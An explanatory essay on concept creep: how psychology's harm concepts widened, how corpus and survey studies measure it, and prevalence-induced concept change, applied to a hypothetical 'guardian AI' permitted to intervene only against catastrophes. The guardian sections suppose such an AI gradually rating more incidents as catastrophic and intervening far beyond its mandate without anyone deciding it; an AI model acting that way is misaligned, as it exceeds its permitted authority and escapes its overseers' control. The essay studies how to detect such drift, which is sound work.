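# Concept creep and the drift of an AI's learned category of threat

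## Concept creep, learned categories and an AI with a narrow mandate

Concept creep is the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term in a 2016 paper, where he argued that six of psychology's concepts (abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma) had come over several decades to cover more kinds of case, and milder cases. Reports of bullying can rise because children have become crueller or because parents and teachers now use the word for things they used to call something else, and concept creep refers only to the change in usage.

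Some AI systems also sort cases into harmful and harmless when they filter posts, flag suspicious network traffic or refuse requests that look dangerous. People train these systems on examples, retrain them on newer ones and correct their errors, and any of these steps could shift what a system treats as a threat. It is an open question whether the category would tend to widen, as the meanings of several human words for harm have. The question matters most for an AI that has a great deal of power but is permitted to use it only against catastrophes, because the scope of that permission would depend on what the AI counts as a catastrophe.

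### How bullying widened

The Norwegian psychologist Dan Olweus gave bullying its first systematic definition in the 1970s, with schoolchildren in mind. According to The Conversation's *Do we claim bullying too often*, he was careful to distinguish it from other aggression between peers, requiring that the behaviour be intentional and repeated and that the person doing it be more powerful than the victim. A single shove in a corridor didn't meet the definition, and neither did a long feud between two equally strong boys, even if it hurt them.

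Each condition has since loosened. Researchers argued that bullying need not always be intentional or repeated, and they widened the idea of power to include differences in popularity or in skill with technology. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, say the word now covers even acts against people of equal or higher power. The term now also applies to adults in offices and to behaviour over the internet, and it includes shunning someone or spreading rumours as well as open intimidation.

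Haslam sorts these changes by direction. Horizontal widening brings in new kinds of case, such as workplace bullying, online bullying and exclusion. Vertical widening brings in milder cases, such as unrepeated or unintended acts. Both can happen at once. For example, a single thoughtless remark in a board meeting differs from the original playground case in both kind and severity. A concept can also shed its milder cases. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, class this as deflation, not creep.

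One change to the concept of bullying fits neither direction well. Many people now take the recipient's perception of intent, harm and power at face value. This keeps the three conditions but changes who decides whether a case meets them. The nearest counterpart in a machine would be a change in which people or other machines supply its training labels.

How these changes came about also matters. Some happened openly, when researchers argued for relaxing a criterion. People then began using the terms more loosely in everyday speech too, and it is hard to identify anyone who decided on that change.

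### A score and a threshold

The edges of a machine's learned category are easier to find than those of a human concept, which psychologists have to infer from texts and surveys. A learned category here means the set of cases a trained system treats alike. The system gives each case a score and counts the case as a member if the score is above a threshold.

Developers can see both parts in the free service that OpenAI offers for detecting harmful text and images. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen kinds of harm, with higher scores meaning more confidence that the harm is present. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the service, gives the example of a frame from a war film. The model scored it 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flagged it only for violence. A developer who wants a different cut-off can ignore the flags and use the scores. With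 a cut-off of 0.3, the same frame would also count as graphic violence, and with one of 0.9 it would not count as violence.

The guide also warns that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. OpenAI has already recalibrated the scores and added categories of harm in the release described in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. After a change like that, a developer who left a cut-off at 0.5 could find the filter catching a wider or narrower set of posts.

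### A guardian with a limited permission

Some proposals involve what can be called a guardian AI, a hypothetical, very capable system with authority only to prevent catastrophes. A mistake by such a system would be much more serious than a filter blocking the wrong post, where the stakes are low.

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) sketches the best-known version of a guardian AI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, imagined a system perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology for up to 200 years while people worked out how to build something better, then hand over to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel gave it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose. Its mandate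 was not really narrow, since it also included helping to abolish disease and scarcity. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "sysop" scenario, from the early 2000s, comes closer to a pure guardian. In it, a superintelligence acts like the system operator on a shared computer, letting people do as they like and intervening only to stop one person from harming another against their will.

In an invented example, an AI guardian watches laboratories, power grids and weapons stores, and rates every incident from 1 to 10 according to how likely it is to end in catastrophe if nobody steps in. The guardian may seal a building or shut down a network if the rating is 7 or higher, but otherwise it may only file a report. A rating of 7 means a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a rating of 5 means a 0.1% chance. In an ordinary year the guardian sees 10,000 incidents, of which 20 rate 7 or higher and another 180 rate 5 or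 6. One incident rated 5 is a freezer failure at a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus. The staff move the samples in time, nothing escapes, and the guardian files a report.

Suppose that a few years later the guardian intervenes 200 times a year instead of 20. People living under it might well conclude that its idea of a catastrophe has widened. The increase could have three quite different causes.

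After retraining, the guardian may give a freezer failure a 7 where it used to give a 5. The written rule still reads "7 or above", so anyone who checks the rule will find it unchanged.

The threshold may have moved. A freezer failure still gets a 5, but the guardian now has permission to act at 5. A legislature might have voted for the change, or software might have lowered the threshold without a vote by recalculating it every year from updated cost estimates.

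Or the category may have stayed the same while the cases changed. Perhaps ten times as many laboratories now handle engineered viruses, and 200 incidents a year really do deserve a 7.

Running an old case, such as the original freezer failure, through the system again can separate these explanations in a way that counting interventions cannot. If the case now gets a 7, the scores have moved. If it still gets a 5 but the guardian acts anyway, the threshold has moved. If it gets a 5 and the guardian files a report, the extra interventions probably come from changes in the world. A fixed collection of such cases with agreed labels is a reference set. It would also detect horizontal widening if it included incidents far from the guardian's business that ought to rate a 1 or a 2, such as a bank failure or a disputed election.

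### Where the line should sit

A wider category is not automatically a mistake, because decision theory sometimes recommends a very low threshold. Let p be the probability that an incident is a real threat. If the guardian acts, there is a chance of 1 − p that it has raised a false alarm, at a cost of C_FA. If it holds back, there is a chance of p that it has missed a real threat, at a cost of C_miss. Acting is cheaper on average when (1 − p) × C_FA is smaller than p × C_miss, and rearranging gives the rule:

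p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The formula assumes that a correct decision does no harm. When the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, so the cut-off is 20%. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the rule to alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. They treat a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a cut-off of about 9%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%, which corresponds to the invented guardian's line at 7.

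Under the rule, it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that loses the whole sum if it approves a fraudulent credit card payment and earns 2% if it approves an honest one. The bank loses $20 if it refuses an honest customer and gains $20 if it refuses a fraudster. On those figures, it should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%, even though it means the same thing by "fraud" in both cases.

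So a large number of false alarms is weak evidence that a category has drifted. Of the incidents exactly on the guardian's 1% line, 99 in every 100 are harmless, and under the rule the guardian should still act on them. If the designers came to believe that a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the line would move to 0.1%, which is a rating of 5. Elkan also describes the limiting case, in which wrongly treating a harmless case as a threat is no worse than correctly leaving it alone, and the best policy is to treat every case as a threat. A guardian that gave no weight to its own false alarms would reach that policy by sound reasoning.

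Designers can also count the same caution twice. Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule under which the analyst escalates any alert the model is very unsure about, even if it falls below the cut-off. In their test the rule could not change any result, because "very unsure" meant a probability between 45% and 55%, and the cut-off was 9%. If the range had extended below 9%, the rule would have lowered the cut-off a second time for a reason the formula had already taken into account.

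All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated probabilities, so that about one in a hundred of the incidents scored at 1% is real. When the probabilities are off, fixed cut-offs stop giving reliable error rates, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out. However, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that for a single fixed cut-off the scores need to be right only at that point, since everywhere else it is enough to know which side a case falls on. A guardian that confuses scores of 2 and 3 therefore does no damage, but small errors between 5 and 7 could multiply its interventions by ten.

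Two of Elkan's results show how easily the scores and the line can stop matching what their designers intended. The first concerns a change in how common real threats are. Suppose a system learned its scores when one incident in ten was a real threat, and it gives a particular incident a 50% chance of being one. Real threats then fall to one incident in a hundred, though threats and non-threats each look the same as before. The correct probability for that incident is now about 8%. A system that still reports 50% is far too ready to act, even though the system itself has not changed. A reference set labeled when threats were more common would not reveal the problem.

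Elkan also proves that changing the proportion of harmless examples in the training data has, in principle, the same effect as moving the threshold. If a system that acts at 50% is retrained with only one in 99 of the harmless examples left in, it should behave like a system that acts at 1%. Elkan doubted that changing the proportion worked well in practice with the common learning methods of the time, and recommended leaving the training data alone and calculating the decision from the probabilities. Still, the proof makes it plausible that a choice about data could move the effective threshold as a side effect, for example when someone removes harmless examples only to make the file smaller.

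### Whether the line could move by itself

Goertzel was not persuaded by the common fear that a powerful AI will want more power, arguing that the saying "power corrupts" is about human psychology and that a system built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to swap them for others.

Goertzel had more trouble with the objection that nobody can specify the goals of such a system exactly, so it might eventually interpret them in a way its makers never intended. Goertzel called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution" and proposed giving the system a further goal of staying open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its instructions, but admitted that it could misread that goal too. Goertzel's case also depends on a nanny being much easier to build than a fully friendly AI. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon concluded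 that making a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully friendly AI.

Category drift is one way the misreading could come about, and an inhibition against changing goals would not obviously prevent it. The wording of the goal "prevent catastrophes" can stay the same while the set of incidents rated 7 grows. The first question is whether "7 or above" could come to cover what used to be "5 or above" without anyone deciding it and without the system wanting more power. Whether such drift becomes dangerous only in a system that pursues goals of its own is a separate, later question.

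## How the widening of harm concepts has been measured in people

The comparison with machines depends on evidence that human concepts of harm have widened. This evidence is hard to get because researchers can't ask psychologists in 1985 to judge today's borderline cases and see whether their answers differ. Instead, some researchers track how writers have used a word over several decades, and others ask people today which borderline cases they would include in a concept.

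### Breadth from sentences

Researchers who use the text-based method assume that a word's meaning can be inferred from the sentences in which it appears. If writers use "bullying" only when they discuss schoolchildren, the sentences containing it will be much alike. If writers also use it for behavior in offices and over the phone, the sentences will vary more, and researchers can use the amount of variation to estimate the word's breadth.

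Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, applied this idea to "mental health" and "mental illness" from 1970 onwards. They used about 794,000 abstracts from psychology journals and about 245,000 general American texts, including novels, magazines, newspapers and television scripts. For each five-year interval, they randomly drew up to 50 sentences containing the term. A language model turned each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. The researchers compared every pair of sentences (1,225 pairs for 50 sentences) and averaged the differences. They repeated the draw ten times and averaged the results to limit the effect of any one unusual sample.

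The difference between two vectors a and b is their cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results gives a · b. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. Two vectors pointing the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1.

Suppose that each vector has only two numbers and a length of 1, and that an interval in the 1980s yields three sentences about bullying. One describes older boys hitting younger ones in a playground, and its vector is (1, 0). The others describe teasing in a classroom and teasing on a school bus, and both have the vector (0.8, 0.6). The playground sentence is at a distance of 0.2 from each of the teasing sentences, which are at a distance of 0 from each other. The average of the three distances is about 0.13.

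In a 2000s interval, a sentence about a manager who leaves an employee out of meetings replaces the one about the school bus. Its vector is (0, 1), so its distance is 1 from the playground sentence and 0.4 from the classroom sentence. Those two are still 0.2 apart, so the average distance is about 0.53, four times the earlier score.

Baes and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how much the uses of a word differ, but not in what way. If the new sentence had described a brain-scanning study of boys who hit each other in playgrounds, it might have been just as far from the others, even though it would not have applied "bullying" to a new kind of case.

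The researchers also ran the measure on a neutral word, "perception", and it broadened in both collections. In the psychology abstracts, "mental health" and "mental illness" broadened too, which the researchers take as support for horizontal widening, but "mental health" narrowed in the general texts. The result for "perception" weakens the case somewhat, because at least part of the rise could come from psychology abstracts becoming more varied whatever their subject. However, time explained more of the variation in the two mental health terms than in "perception" on most of the study's measures. A stricter check, which the researchers leave to later work, would be to shuffle the dates on the texts and measure again, because any trend that remained would have to come from the method.

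### Which words broadened

Three studies have used versions of this measure on words that concept creep is supposed to affect. Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, studied five of these words in psychology abstracts. They built the vector for each sentence by averaging the vectors of the words near the target word. Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, repeated the analysis with a newer kind of word vector and added general American text. Iacob and Uban (2026), in *A Computational Analysis of the Emergence of Therapy-speak in Social Media*, compared thirteen words in psychology abstracts and Reddit comments from 2010 onward.

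| Word | Psychology abstracts, 1980s to 2010s (Vylomova and colleagues) | Psychology abstracts, 1980s to 2010s (Vylomova and Haslam) | General American text (Vylomova and Haslam) | Psychology abstracts since 2010 (Iacob and Uban) | General Reddit since 2010 (Iacob and Uban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Broadened | Broadened steadily | Broadened slightly | Broadened | Narrowed |
| Bullying | Broadened | Broadened, then narrowed in the 2010s | Little change | Broadened | Narrowed |
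| Harassment | Broadened | Broadened, then levelled off | Broadened in the 2000s | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Prejudice | Narrowed somewhat | Narrowed in the 2010s | Broadened | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Trauma | Flat | Broadened slightly | Unclear, with few early uses | Broadened | Broadened |

"Addiction" fits the theory best. Vylomova and Haslam also listed the words with the closest vectors to it in each decade. In psychology abstracts from the 1980s, nearly all of these words were about drugs, with "heroin", "narcotic" and "methadone" near the top. By the 2010s the list also included "internet", "gaming" and "cybersex". In general American text, "addiction" remained mostly associated with drugs and alcohol.

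The results for the other words are less consistent. "Prejudice" narrowed in psychology abstracts while moving closer to "microinsult" and "microassault", terms for slights that earlier researchers would probably not have counted. That looks like vertical widening, even though the word's breadth score fell. "Trauma", often the first example people give of concept creep, hardly moved in the 2019 study. Vylomova and Haslam introduce their results by reporting that most of the concepts became broader and milder. Their conclusion, which matches the table better, describes "trauma" and "prejudice" as relatively static and the paths of the five words as "neither consistent nor linear".

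Both of the earlier studies found that most of the words changed meaning fastest between the 1980s and the 1990s and more slowly afterwards. If each widening led to more widening without limit, we would expect the change to speed up.

Iacob and Uban's Reddit results are weaker evidence against concept creep outside universities than they first appear. Of their thirteen words, nine broadened in psychology abstracts, but only three did so on general Reddit and the other ten narrowed. One of the ten was "toxic". Around 2010 its neighbours on Reddit included "chemical" and "health", and from 2015 it moved sharply towards "masculinity" and "relationship". People had begun applying the word to a new kind of case, yet its breadth score fell, probably because the new use became so common that it crowded out the rest and the sentences grew more alike. A falling score therefore doesn't show that people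 have become stricter about what they call toxic. The classification is also coarse, since Iacob and Uban sorted the words by whether a fitted line sloped up or down, and some of the slopes may be slight.

### Severity from neighbouring words

None of this separates milder cases from new kinds of case. To measure the spread to milder cases, or vertical widening, Baes, Vylomova and colleagues (2023) developed a second measure in *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology*. They took the five words on either side of every use of "trauma" in psychology abstracts and looked each one up in a published list of nearly 14,000 English words. Volunteers had rated each listed word from 1 to 9 for how happy and how excited it made them feel. The researchers reversed the happiness rating, so that unpleasant words score high, and added the two ratings to get a severity score from 2 to 18.

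"War" has a happiness rating of 2.23, or 7.77 when reversed, and an excitement rating of 6.27, for a total of 14.04. "Peace" has a reversed happiness rating of 2.25 and an excitement rating of 4.65, for a total of 6.90. (The paper's totals are both one point lower because it subtracts happiness from 9 instead of 10. This doesn't affect trends, since the difference is the same for every word.) The average score of all the neighbouring words in a given year shows how negative and intense the words around "trauma" were that year. If the average falls, the researchers infer that people are applying "trauma" to milder events.

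It did fall between 1974 and 2017, which agrees with the history of the diagnosis that the same researchers recount. The first examples of traumatic events in the American psychiatric manual included rape, military combat and natural disasters, and later additions included business losses and marital conflict.

Xiao and colleagues expected the words "anxiety" and "depression" to become less severe in meaning. They used the same method on psychology abstracts and general American text from 1970 to 2018, but severity rose for both words in both collections. The trend was strongest for "anxiety" in the abstracts, where the year accounted for 73% of the variation in the severity score, and weaker in the other three cases, where it accounted for between 13% and 34%.

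The neighbouring words may explain this. "Disorder" has a severity score of 10.1 and "symptom" 9.8, well above the average of 7.9, and both became more common near "anxiety". "Anxiety" and "depression" also became each other's most frequent neighbour, and "depression" scores 11.8. A writer who uses the stock phrase "anxiety and depression" therefore raises the measured severity of "anxiety", even when the worries described are mild. Xiao and colleagues concede that people may now use clinical language for everyday distress, in which case vertical widening would appear on this index as rising severity. They still think "pathologizing" describes their results better than concept creep does.

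Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, looked for the source of the rise. They applied the severity measure to the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles published between 1970 and 2023. Severity rose for "depression", but "anxiety" and "trauma" showed no significant change. They then scored each passage by how closely its vocabulary resembled talk about mental health. Once they held that score constant, the year no longer had a significant effect on the severity of "depression". Passages about mental health use more severe language than passages about the economy, and the newspaper had come to use "depression" more often in passages about mental health.

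The names of specific disorders, such as schizophrenia, similarly declined in severity as a group. But when Pisl and colleagues examined the 19 names that were common enough to test individually, 18 showed no change and one rose. A group average can fall if journalists write more about the milder disorders and less about the severe ones, even if none of the names changes its meaning. The same problem arises with the guardian that intervenes more often because the world now contains more engineered viruses.

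Researchers can also look for vertical widening indirectly. If writers increasingly specify "serious" or "severe" mental illness, then "mental illness" on its own may have come to suggest something milder. Baes and colleagues (2024) counted how often eleven such adjectives came before the term. The proportion rose and later fell in psychology abstracts, and showed no trend in general text.

The best textual evidence for vertical widening is therefore limited to the word "trauma" in psychology abstracts. The *New York Times* result does not refute it, because the newspaper is a different kind of source and had only 1,559 uses of the word, compared with more than 25,000 in the abstracts. But the idea that psychiatry as a whole has been lowering its standards has less support than its popularity suggests. Baes and colleagues' paper on trauma cites an analysis by Fabian Fabiano and Haslam of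 the American diagnostic manual from 1980 to 2013, which found evidence against a general broadening of mental disorder.

### Asking people where they draw the line

Surveys measure the category more directly, because researchers can describe a case and ask whether it belongs. In *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, McGrath and Haslam (2020) wrote 66 short stories about possible cases of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma, and kept the ten that worked best for each concept. In one, a fifteen-year-old boy has moved to another state for his father's job and is finding it hard to make friends. Participants rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they agree that this is an example of trauma. A higher average across the 40 stories indicates broader concepts of harm.

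McGrath and Haslam constructed the scale using 350 American online workers, then tested it on another 301 and on 341 psychology undergraduates from a different national background. People with a broad concept of bullying also tended to have broad concepts of the other harms, including mental disorder, which has little obvious connection to bullying. The correlations between the four concepts ranged from 0.23 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

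People with broad harm concepts might simply define all categories broadly. To check, the researchers asked questions such as whether yeast is an animal and whether chess is a sport. Breadth on these questions had a weak positive correlation with breadth of harm concepts among the online workers (0.22) and a slightly negative one among the students (−0.12). Broad harm concepts therefore seem to reflect something particular to harm.

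In the second sample, the best predictors of broad concepts were a morality centred on preventing harm (a correlation of 0.44) and liberal politics (0.40). The link with politics was much weaker among the students, at 0.16. Women had slightly broader concepts than men in both samples. People who were more upset by injustice to others also had slightly broader concepts, but people who were more sensitive to injustice against themselves did not. This pattern fits better with concern for other people than with the popular picture of fragile students looking for reasons to feel wounded.

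All four of these concepts matter more to the political left, however, so the link with liberal politics might come from the choice of concepts. In *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, Harper, Purser and Baguley added three that they expected to matter more to conservatives: sexual deviance, personal responsibility and terrorism. They surveyed 592 people in the UK in 2017 and 621 in the US in 2021. Participants rated how representative each act was of a category, from 0 to 100 on a slider.

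In both countries, liberals had broader versions of the liberal concepts overall, and conservatives had broader versions of the conservative ones. The pattern was stronger in the American sample, and it had exceptions. In the UK, for instance, liberals rated common bad experiences as weaker examples of trauma than conservatives did.

Terrorism is the concept in these studies closest to an AI's category of threat. The researchers divided it into four areas. Participants largely agreed about the central one, political violence, such as shooting a politician, which had a median rating of 99 among American liberals and 98.4 among American conservatives. They disagreed about activism, with examples ranging from setting fire to a supermarket to occupying a national museum so that it had to close for the day. The median rating for activism was 30.4 among American liberals and 60.8 among American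 conservatives, while the UK medians were much closer, at 48 and 54.4. Ratings of leaks and threats to hack government databases showed no clear political pattern. British liberals rated political violence higher than British conservatives did (96.5 against 87.6), so conservatives did not always have the broader concept.

If a developer trained a threat detector on ratings like these and set the threshold at 50, the typical American liberal and the typical American conservative would disagree about whether activism crossed it, but they would hardly differ over an assassination. A developer who tested the detector only on clear cases like assassination could easily fail to notice whose concept of threat it had learned.

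The slider doesn't distinguish cases that are untypical of a concept from cases that fall outside it, though. A penguin is not very representative of birds, but it is a bird. Someone who gives a museum occupation a 30 could mean that it isn't terrorism or that it is a mild and untypical form of it. McGrath and Haslam's question is better here because it asks whether the case is an example. Both surveys also combine milder cases and new kinds of case in a single score. *Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts* separates them for mental disorder, with seven questions about milder cases (vertical breadth) and fifteen about new kinds (horizontal breadth). The researchers tested these questions on 298 Americans.

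### Why a survey taken once cannot show change

These differences don't show that the people with broader concepts are the ones who changed. Suppose liberals today give a set of borderline acts an average rating of 60 and conservatives give them 40. The ratings would be the same if both groups had started at 40 and the liberals had moved up, if both had started at 60 and the conservatives had moved down, or if the gap were a hundred years old.

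Harper and colleagues say they cannot show that concepts are expanding. Their two samples were collected four and a half years apart, and they consider whether the larger political differences in the second might reflect change over time. But the samples also come from different countries, and events such as the Black Lives Matter protests may have affected how Americans thought about activism in 2021.

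If concepts of harm widened over the past fifty years and people kept the meanings they grew up with, older people should have narrower concepts. McGrath and Haslam predicted this but didn't find it. In their second sample, the correlation between age and breadth of concepts was −0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps people update their concepts throughout their lives, so that comparing age groups wouldn't reveal a real historical change. The researchers also point out that a 65-year-old who does paid tasks online may be unusual for that age. Or the public's concepts may have changed less than the theory supposes.

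Researchers could settle the matter by giving the 40 stories to comparable samples of people every ten years, using the stories as a reference set. Machines are much easier to study this way, because a developer who has kept an old version of a system can run it and the new version on the same cases in an afternoon.

### What might have caused the widening

Haslam attributes the widening to a rising sensitivity to harm in Western societies. McGrath and Haslam cite an analysis of Google Books by Melissa Wheeler and colleagues, in which words related to harm became steeply more frequent from 1980 onwards. The survey results also fit this explanation, since people who care more about harm have broader concepts of it. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, because the survey compares people at one time and so doesn't measure change, and the word counts are partly circular. A word that covers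 more cases will come up more often even if nobody cares more about harm than before.

"Sensitivity" could also mean two things that the human studies don't separate. A teacher who used to ignore cruel remarks and now reports them as bullying may believe they do more damage than he used to think, or may have the same view of the damage but be less willing to risk overlooking it. In a machine, the first would be a change in the scores and the second a change in the threshold. Rising sensitivity could affect a machine even if the machine feels no concern. The people who write its guidelines and label its examples may become more sensitive, and the system can learn from their labels or from newer text.

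People may also widen harm concepts on purpose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "opprobrium entrepreneurs" for people who stretch a term of condemnation to cover conduct they want others to condemn. Researchers widened the concept of bullying deliberately, arguing openly for dropping some of its original conditions. That example doesn't show how much of the overall change is deliberate, and none of the corpus studies measures this. Harper and colleagues suggest a related motive, moral grandstanding, in which people exaggerate moral problems to win admiration from their own side, but they did not test whether it explained their participants' answers.

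These motives are purely social. A filter that scores posts has no allies to impress, and even a system that imitated grandstanding would be copying people who had such motives. A successful campaign could still give a machine a new definition. If a legislature added disputed elections to the list of catastrophes that the guardian may prevent, the guardian's mandate would immediately widen horizontally. But the legislature would have chosen that change, so it would not be unnoticed drift.

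A less obvious possible cause is frequency of use. As a word becomes popular, people use it in new situations, and some of those uses become established. Baes and colleagues tested whether increases in the frequency of "trauma" came before declines in its severity, using a statistical model that economists use to check whether one series of numbers helps predict another. They report that the two trends may be linked, and they cite earlier work in which frequency also predicted the word's breadth. This doesn't prove that frequency caused the changes, since something else, such as the new diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder in 1980, could have caused both the popularity and the milder uses. In an AI, applying a label often doesn't change a model whose parameters are fixed, but it could affect a successor trained on that model's labels.

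The remaining explanation is that serious harm has become rarer. As life gets safer, people may turn their attention to lesser harms and start using the old words for them. Steven Pinker has argued that life has become safer, but the corpus studies don't compare actual rates of bullying or abuse with changes in the breadth of those words, so they can't show that a decline in harm broadened them. The explanation also fits some concepts poorly, such as depression. Xiao and colleagues mention reported increases in depression and leave open whether these are related to the clinical language now surrounding the word.

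Of all the proposed causes, the growing rarity of real threats has the most direct counterpart in a machine. Real threats make up some proportion of the cases any sorting system sees, and that proportion can fall whether or not the system has anything like a culture. Researchers can also test this cause in a laboratory by making the clear cases rarer and observing how people judge the rest, as David Levari and colleagues did in 2018.

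## What happens to judgment when clear cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students a thousand dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For the first 200 dots, half came from the blue end of the range. That share then stayed the same for some students, but for the others it fell to 40%, then 28%, then 16%, and then 6% from the 351st dot onwards. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The students whose mix of colours stayed the same judged the last 200 dots almost exactly as they had judged the first 200.

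The researchers call this prevalence-induced concept change, the tendency to count more borderline cases as members of a category when clear members become rare. Unlike the studies of texts, these experiments can test whether rarity causes a category to widen, because the researchers controlled how common the clear cases were. However, one sitting at a computer is very different from several decades of cultural change.

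### Dots, faces and research proposals

The shift appeared in students' answers about dots that were neither clearly blue nor clearly purple. It made no detectable difference whether the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% gradually or all at once. When the researchers instead raised the share from 6% to 50% for 22 students, those students became less willing to call the ambiguous dots blue. This kind of widening should therefore be reversible if clear cases become common again.

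The experiment closest to the guardian's task used a series of 60 computer-generated faces, made by blending faces that people had rated as most and least threatening. Then 48 students made 800 judgments of "threat" or "no threat". When threatening faces became rare, on the same schedule as the blue dots, the students began to label some faces "threat" that they had previously labeled "no threat".

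In the last experiment, 84 students played members of a board that decides whether scientists may run a study. They read 240 short proposals, which other people had already rated for how acceptable they were. In one harmless proposal, participants list the cities they would most like to visit. In a clearly unethical one, they lick a piece of frozen human faeces. In an ambiguous one, the researchers hand out a plant that causes itching and call it a natural remedy for itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

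It is hard to say how large these shifts were in everyday terms, because Levari and colleagues report them as curves and statistical model coefficients and give no single percentage. The samples were small, with 21 to 91 people per experiment, all of them Harvard students. But the effect appeared in all seven experiments, with materials as different as colours and research ethics.

The researchers also point out that "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer, and neither does "Is this face threatening?" So the experiments show that the same person gave different answers about the same dot depending on what else had been on the screen, not that the students ended up with the wrong concept of blue. That inconsistency alone would be a problem in a guardian whose power is limited by law.

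### Warnings and payment

In two experiments, neither warnings nor instructions to be consistent prevented the effect. In the first, researchers told 39 students at the start whether blue dots would become less common, and the students who were warned still widened their concept of blue. In the second, with 91 students, they told some participants to do their best to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again, and gave others the same instruction plus a promise of $10 to each of the five most consistent people in the study. Both groups' judgments still shifted.

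The chance to win money seems to have removed a good part of the effect, although summaries often cite this result as proof that nothing helps. On the scale of the researchers' model, the shift was 22.0 for students with no special instruction, 27.8 for those told to be consistent, and 15.3 for those who were told to be consistent and could also win money. A bigger prize might have reduced the shift further. The researchers don't explain why the shift was larger with the instruction alone, and groups of roughly two dozen students are too small to conclude that asking people to be consistent makes them less so. Still, these results give no sign that telling an overseer to "apply the same standard as last year" would be enough.

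Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, tried the procedure on one of Haslam's original concepts. They asked 138 students in Germany, none of them studying medicine or psychology, whether each of 240 statements described part of a mental illness. Some statements were clear cases, such as a person who can't tell whether things are real or happening in their mind. Others were ambiguous, such as a person who has few social contacts and tends to withdraw, or merely unattractive, such as a person who smacks their lips while eating. For about half of the students, the share of clear cases fell from a third to about 4%.

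Compared with the students whose mix stayed the same, these students became more inclined to see mental illness. The odds ratio was 1.66, where 1 would mean that both groups' answers had changed in the same way during the experiment. Multiplying even odds by 1.66 raises the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 62%. The researchers describe the effect as small, and the evidence for it is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.02. They estimated the study's statistical power at about 65%, meaning that if the true effect were as large as the one they observed, a study of this size would detect it about two times in three. However, a power estimate made from the observed effect mostly restates the p-value. The result agrees with the Harvard experiments, but it needs a larger replication before anyone uses it to explain how psychiatry's concepts have changed.

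### Two explanations

One explanation is that each judgment affects the next, so an ambiguous dot may look bluer just after a purple dot and more purple just after a blue one. Suppose each of these shifts is one shade. When half of the dots are blue, the shifts cancel out on average. When 94 in 100 are purple, the average shift is 0.88 of a shade towards blue (0.94 − 0.06), so some dots that used to fall just short of blue are now judged blue.

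On this account, people make the same small errors throughout, but those errors stop cancelling out when clear cases become rare. One good piece of evidence is that a model of carry-over effects, fitted to people's answers while the mix of cases is stable, can predict how far their answers will shift when the mix changes.

People's judgments depend on their previous answers as well as the previous dots. Someone who tends to repeat their last answer will mostly repeat "not blue" once blue dots are rare, which works against the widening of "blue". *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* reports that older people shifted less than younger people in judging both colours and ethical questions. Repetition may be why, since in a computational model, the older participants' tendency to repeat their answers accounted for part of the difference.

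The other main explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s to describe how people judge things in comparison with other things. Researchers have since found support for it in judgments of wages, tips and the sweetness of drinks. In the notation of *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a paper about how satisfied people are with payments, the judgment J of a case is:

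J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the case's position within the range, from 0 for the lowest case in the comparison to 1 for the highest. F is its rank, expressed as the proportion of the other cases that fall below it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much R and F each count.

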